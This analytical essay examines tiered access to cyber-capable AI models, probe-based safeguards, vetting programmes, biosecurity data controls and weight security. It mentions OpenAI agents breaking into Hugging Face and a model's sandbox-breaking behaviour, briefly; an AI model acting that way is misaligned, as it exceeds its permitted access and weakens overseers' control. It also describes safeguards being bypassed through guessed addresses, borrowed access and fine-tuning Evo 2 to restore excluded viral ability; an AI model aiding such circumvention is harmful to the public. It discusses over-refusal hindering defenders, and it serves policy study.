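Access tiers can differ greatly in what they allow. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. But GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't clearly more capable, since it beat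 Sol on one test of writing attacks and lost to it on another. Much of what Daybreak Red adds is therefore permission to do advanced work, rather than greater skill at it.

In April 2026, Anthropic at first withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to a group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. It explained that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. In June, it began releasing one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders.

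The September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the company separates them. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes, and flags anything related to cyberattacks or security. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so Fable performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

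Anthropic's tests suggest that the limiting step is writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. In trials on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw 78.7% of the time and the less restricted Opus 5 79.4% of the time. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Starting from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Anthropic's rules fit this pattern. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code but blocks exploit writing. A component list would also need to include the training methods behind the ability to write exploits, which the rules don't identify.

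### How Anthropic vets applicants

In October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its other vetting programme and created three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks, exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
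| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show government identification, and companies also give their registration details. To get Red Team Access, an organisation must attest to security measures, including background checks and control of outgoing network traffic. A testing firm can prove its experience with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A small firm without either needs at least a year in business, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

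By default, Anthropic keeps records of what approved users do so that it can look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. The approval checks are good evidence of identity and competence, but weaker evidence of what a dishonest employee of an approved firm might do.

### Whether the cyber restrictions worked

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 attempts (68%) succeeded. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives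 almost the same success rate, 67.6%, for the model without safeguards.

So the tiers do sort users when requests are straightforward. A criminal would disguise the request, which is a harder test. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, but it says breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult, not impossible. People can also get around the vetting. A group on the chat service Discord reportedly reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

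None of this shows how many attacks the restrictions prevented. To estimate that, investigators would have to record which AI model attackers used in real break-ins and whether they had first tried a restricted one.

### Data on dangerous viruses

Data is the proposed bottleneck for AI models of biology. Training such a model takes far less compute than training the largest language models, and much of the software is public. But new laboratory measurements are hard to replace.

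In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed five "biosecurity data levels" in the journal *Science*. The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Most biological data would fall in the lowest level and be open to everyone. The strictest controls would apply to a small share, mainly data that connect changes in a virus with traits such as easier spread between people. To use restricted data, researchers would have to identify themselves and, for the most sensitive data, work inside a secure computer system.

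Medical researchers already accept similar rules for human genetic data, which some databases release only for approved purposes to protect donors' privacy. That precedent shows controlled access can work, but it provides no evidence about which viral data matter most.

The best evidence on that question comes from Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025. They trained it to predict the next letter in genetic sequences from across the living world. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data because they didn't want a public model to help anyone design human viruses. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria.

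At first the exclusion seemed to work. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) reports that the model predicted the excluded sequences poorly, and that its predictions of how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses were little better than guesses.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) then tried to undo the exclusion. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, which made it better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen. It also gained some ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although the fine-tuning data didn't include that virus. Given one variant that escapes immunity and one that doesn't, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

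*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that Evo 2's internal activations contained some relevant information even before fine-tuning. A model can therefore still infer some things from related sequences about a group of viruses left out of the training data.

These results partly support treating data as the bottleneck, since the ability was weak without the data and improved when researchers added them. But excluding the data was a weak barrier, because Evo 2's weights and the missing genomes were both public. The restored ability was also slight, and recognising a variant is far from making a working virus.

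Data levels would do little about genomes that anyone can already download, but they could be more effective for new, unpublished measurements. To decide which data deserve a high level, a trusted team could train the same model with and without a restricted dataset, then try to make up the difference in performance with public data. If they succeeded, restricting the dataset would mostly burden vaccine researchers.

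### Weights and secret methods inside laboratories

Vetting customers achieves little if somebody can steal the model. As with publication, the bottleneck depends on who gets the component. It is the weights for a criminal group that can't afford the training run, but it may be the methods for a rich rival that can. This judgement is based mainly on costs, because outsiders have little evidence of what thieves have done with stolen weights or methods.

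*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory and steal its weights. It described five levels of protection, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. Shah and colleagues recommend the basic measure of limiting how many people can reach the weights without anyone else's approval. Most researchers would train and test models through software that never gives them the weights.

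OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypts Astra's saved versions, has tightened access to them, and monitors any work in which the model uses tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI also paused projects that didn't comply until they did.

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, copying out a one-terabyte file of weights would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit would not give the team that time if someone copied a 20-kilobyte description of a secret training method, which would take about a sixtieth of a second.

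Methods are therefore harder to protect, and past incidents fit this. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had taken details of OpenAI's technology from an internal staff forum the year before, without reaching the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. He had copied text from internal files into the notes program on his laptop.

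It is hard to tell whether security for weights has worked, because a thief leaves the original file in place. A laboratory may not know about a theft, and it may not announce one that it discovers. Some known leaks, including Llama's, involved copies that developers had given to outsiders. In another such case, in January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models.

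Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of security for weights and for algorithmic secrets as "medium", and that of structured access as "high". They give only a "low" rating to two measures that could preserve some control after a leak: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock dangerous abilities. If the second measure had existed, it could have stopped the Evo 2 workaround.

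A laboratory can restrict knowledge of its methods to the people who need it. This slows research, since engineers often solve problems by seeing what another team did. A component list could limit the slowdown by identifying the few methods worth restricting, though the laboratory would also have to protect the list.

### Whether vetting favours the large and the rich

At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's estimate that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few organisations in small countries could meet that description, even if they badly needed help.

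The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states some of the reasons for refusal. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to share its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For the highest tier, it reviews every applicant with the US government, which has its own interests in who gets these abilities.

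Anthropic can reply that securing a widely used program protects millions of people who never apply. Individuals and small firms also have their own routes into the programme, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to secure open-source software. The concern about compelled access is reasonable too, because an honest company can't always refuse its own government. But an American company can't always refuse its government either, and an applicant can't fix the problem by improving its security.

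Approval rates by country would show how much of the imbalance comes from these rules. If Anthropic refused certified testers in Kenya three times as often as those in Germany who submitted equally good evidence, it should have to explain what risk justifies the difference. If approval rates are similar but few Kenyans apply, cheaper certificates and help with applications would do more good. An independent appeal would be useful in either case, because Anthropic currently both writes the rules and decides every application.

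### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across frontier models. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2, the November successor to Fable 5.1, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the earlier blocks hindered users without adding protection.

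The reply is that defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, and much of that work is already unrestricted. Companies with a Claude Enterprise subscription can also use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5.2, without joining the vetting programme. Restrictions hinder defenders more when they have to prove that a flaw is dangerous before anyone will fix it.

The better model does find more flaws. In a test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, but that total comes from only 33 reports and doesn't show how many flaws the partners would have found with a public model.

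A trial could settle much of this. Anthropic could give some qualified applicants, chosen at random, immediate access and the rest access three months later, then compare how many serious flaws each group repaired. The difference would measure how much waiting for access slows defenders' repairs, and a small difference would mean that the restrictions hinder defenders less than critics fear.

### When open models catch up

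The best open models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, so restricting access to a closed model may soon offer no protection. No company can block requests to an open model or close its users' accounts. Once an open model catches up, attackers could use it freely while defenders were still applying for access to a better one.

Anthropic argues that a head start of months still matters, because Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before comparable models became generally available. As with delayed publication, the time helps only if defenders use it to install the fixes.

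The restrictions on Fable and Mythos would also lose their value in two steps. Once an open model writes exploits better than Opus 4.8, an attacker whose request Fable blocks could get better help from that model than from Opus 4.8's answer, though access to Mythos would still be an advantage. Attackers would no longer need Fable or Mythos once they can run an open model that matches Mythos.

Independent testers could check for both steps by running the best open models on the same exploit tests every few months. They should also report what share of serious flaws defenders have repaired, which shows whether the delay was useful. When an open model matches the restricted one on realistic tasks, the company should stop requiring defenders to apply for access, because attackers can already download a model with the same ability.
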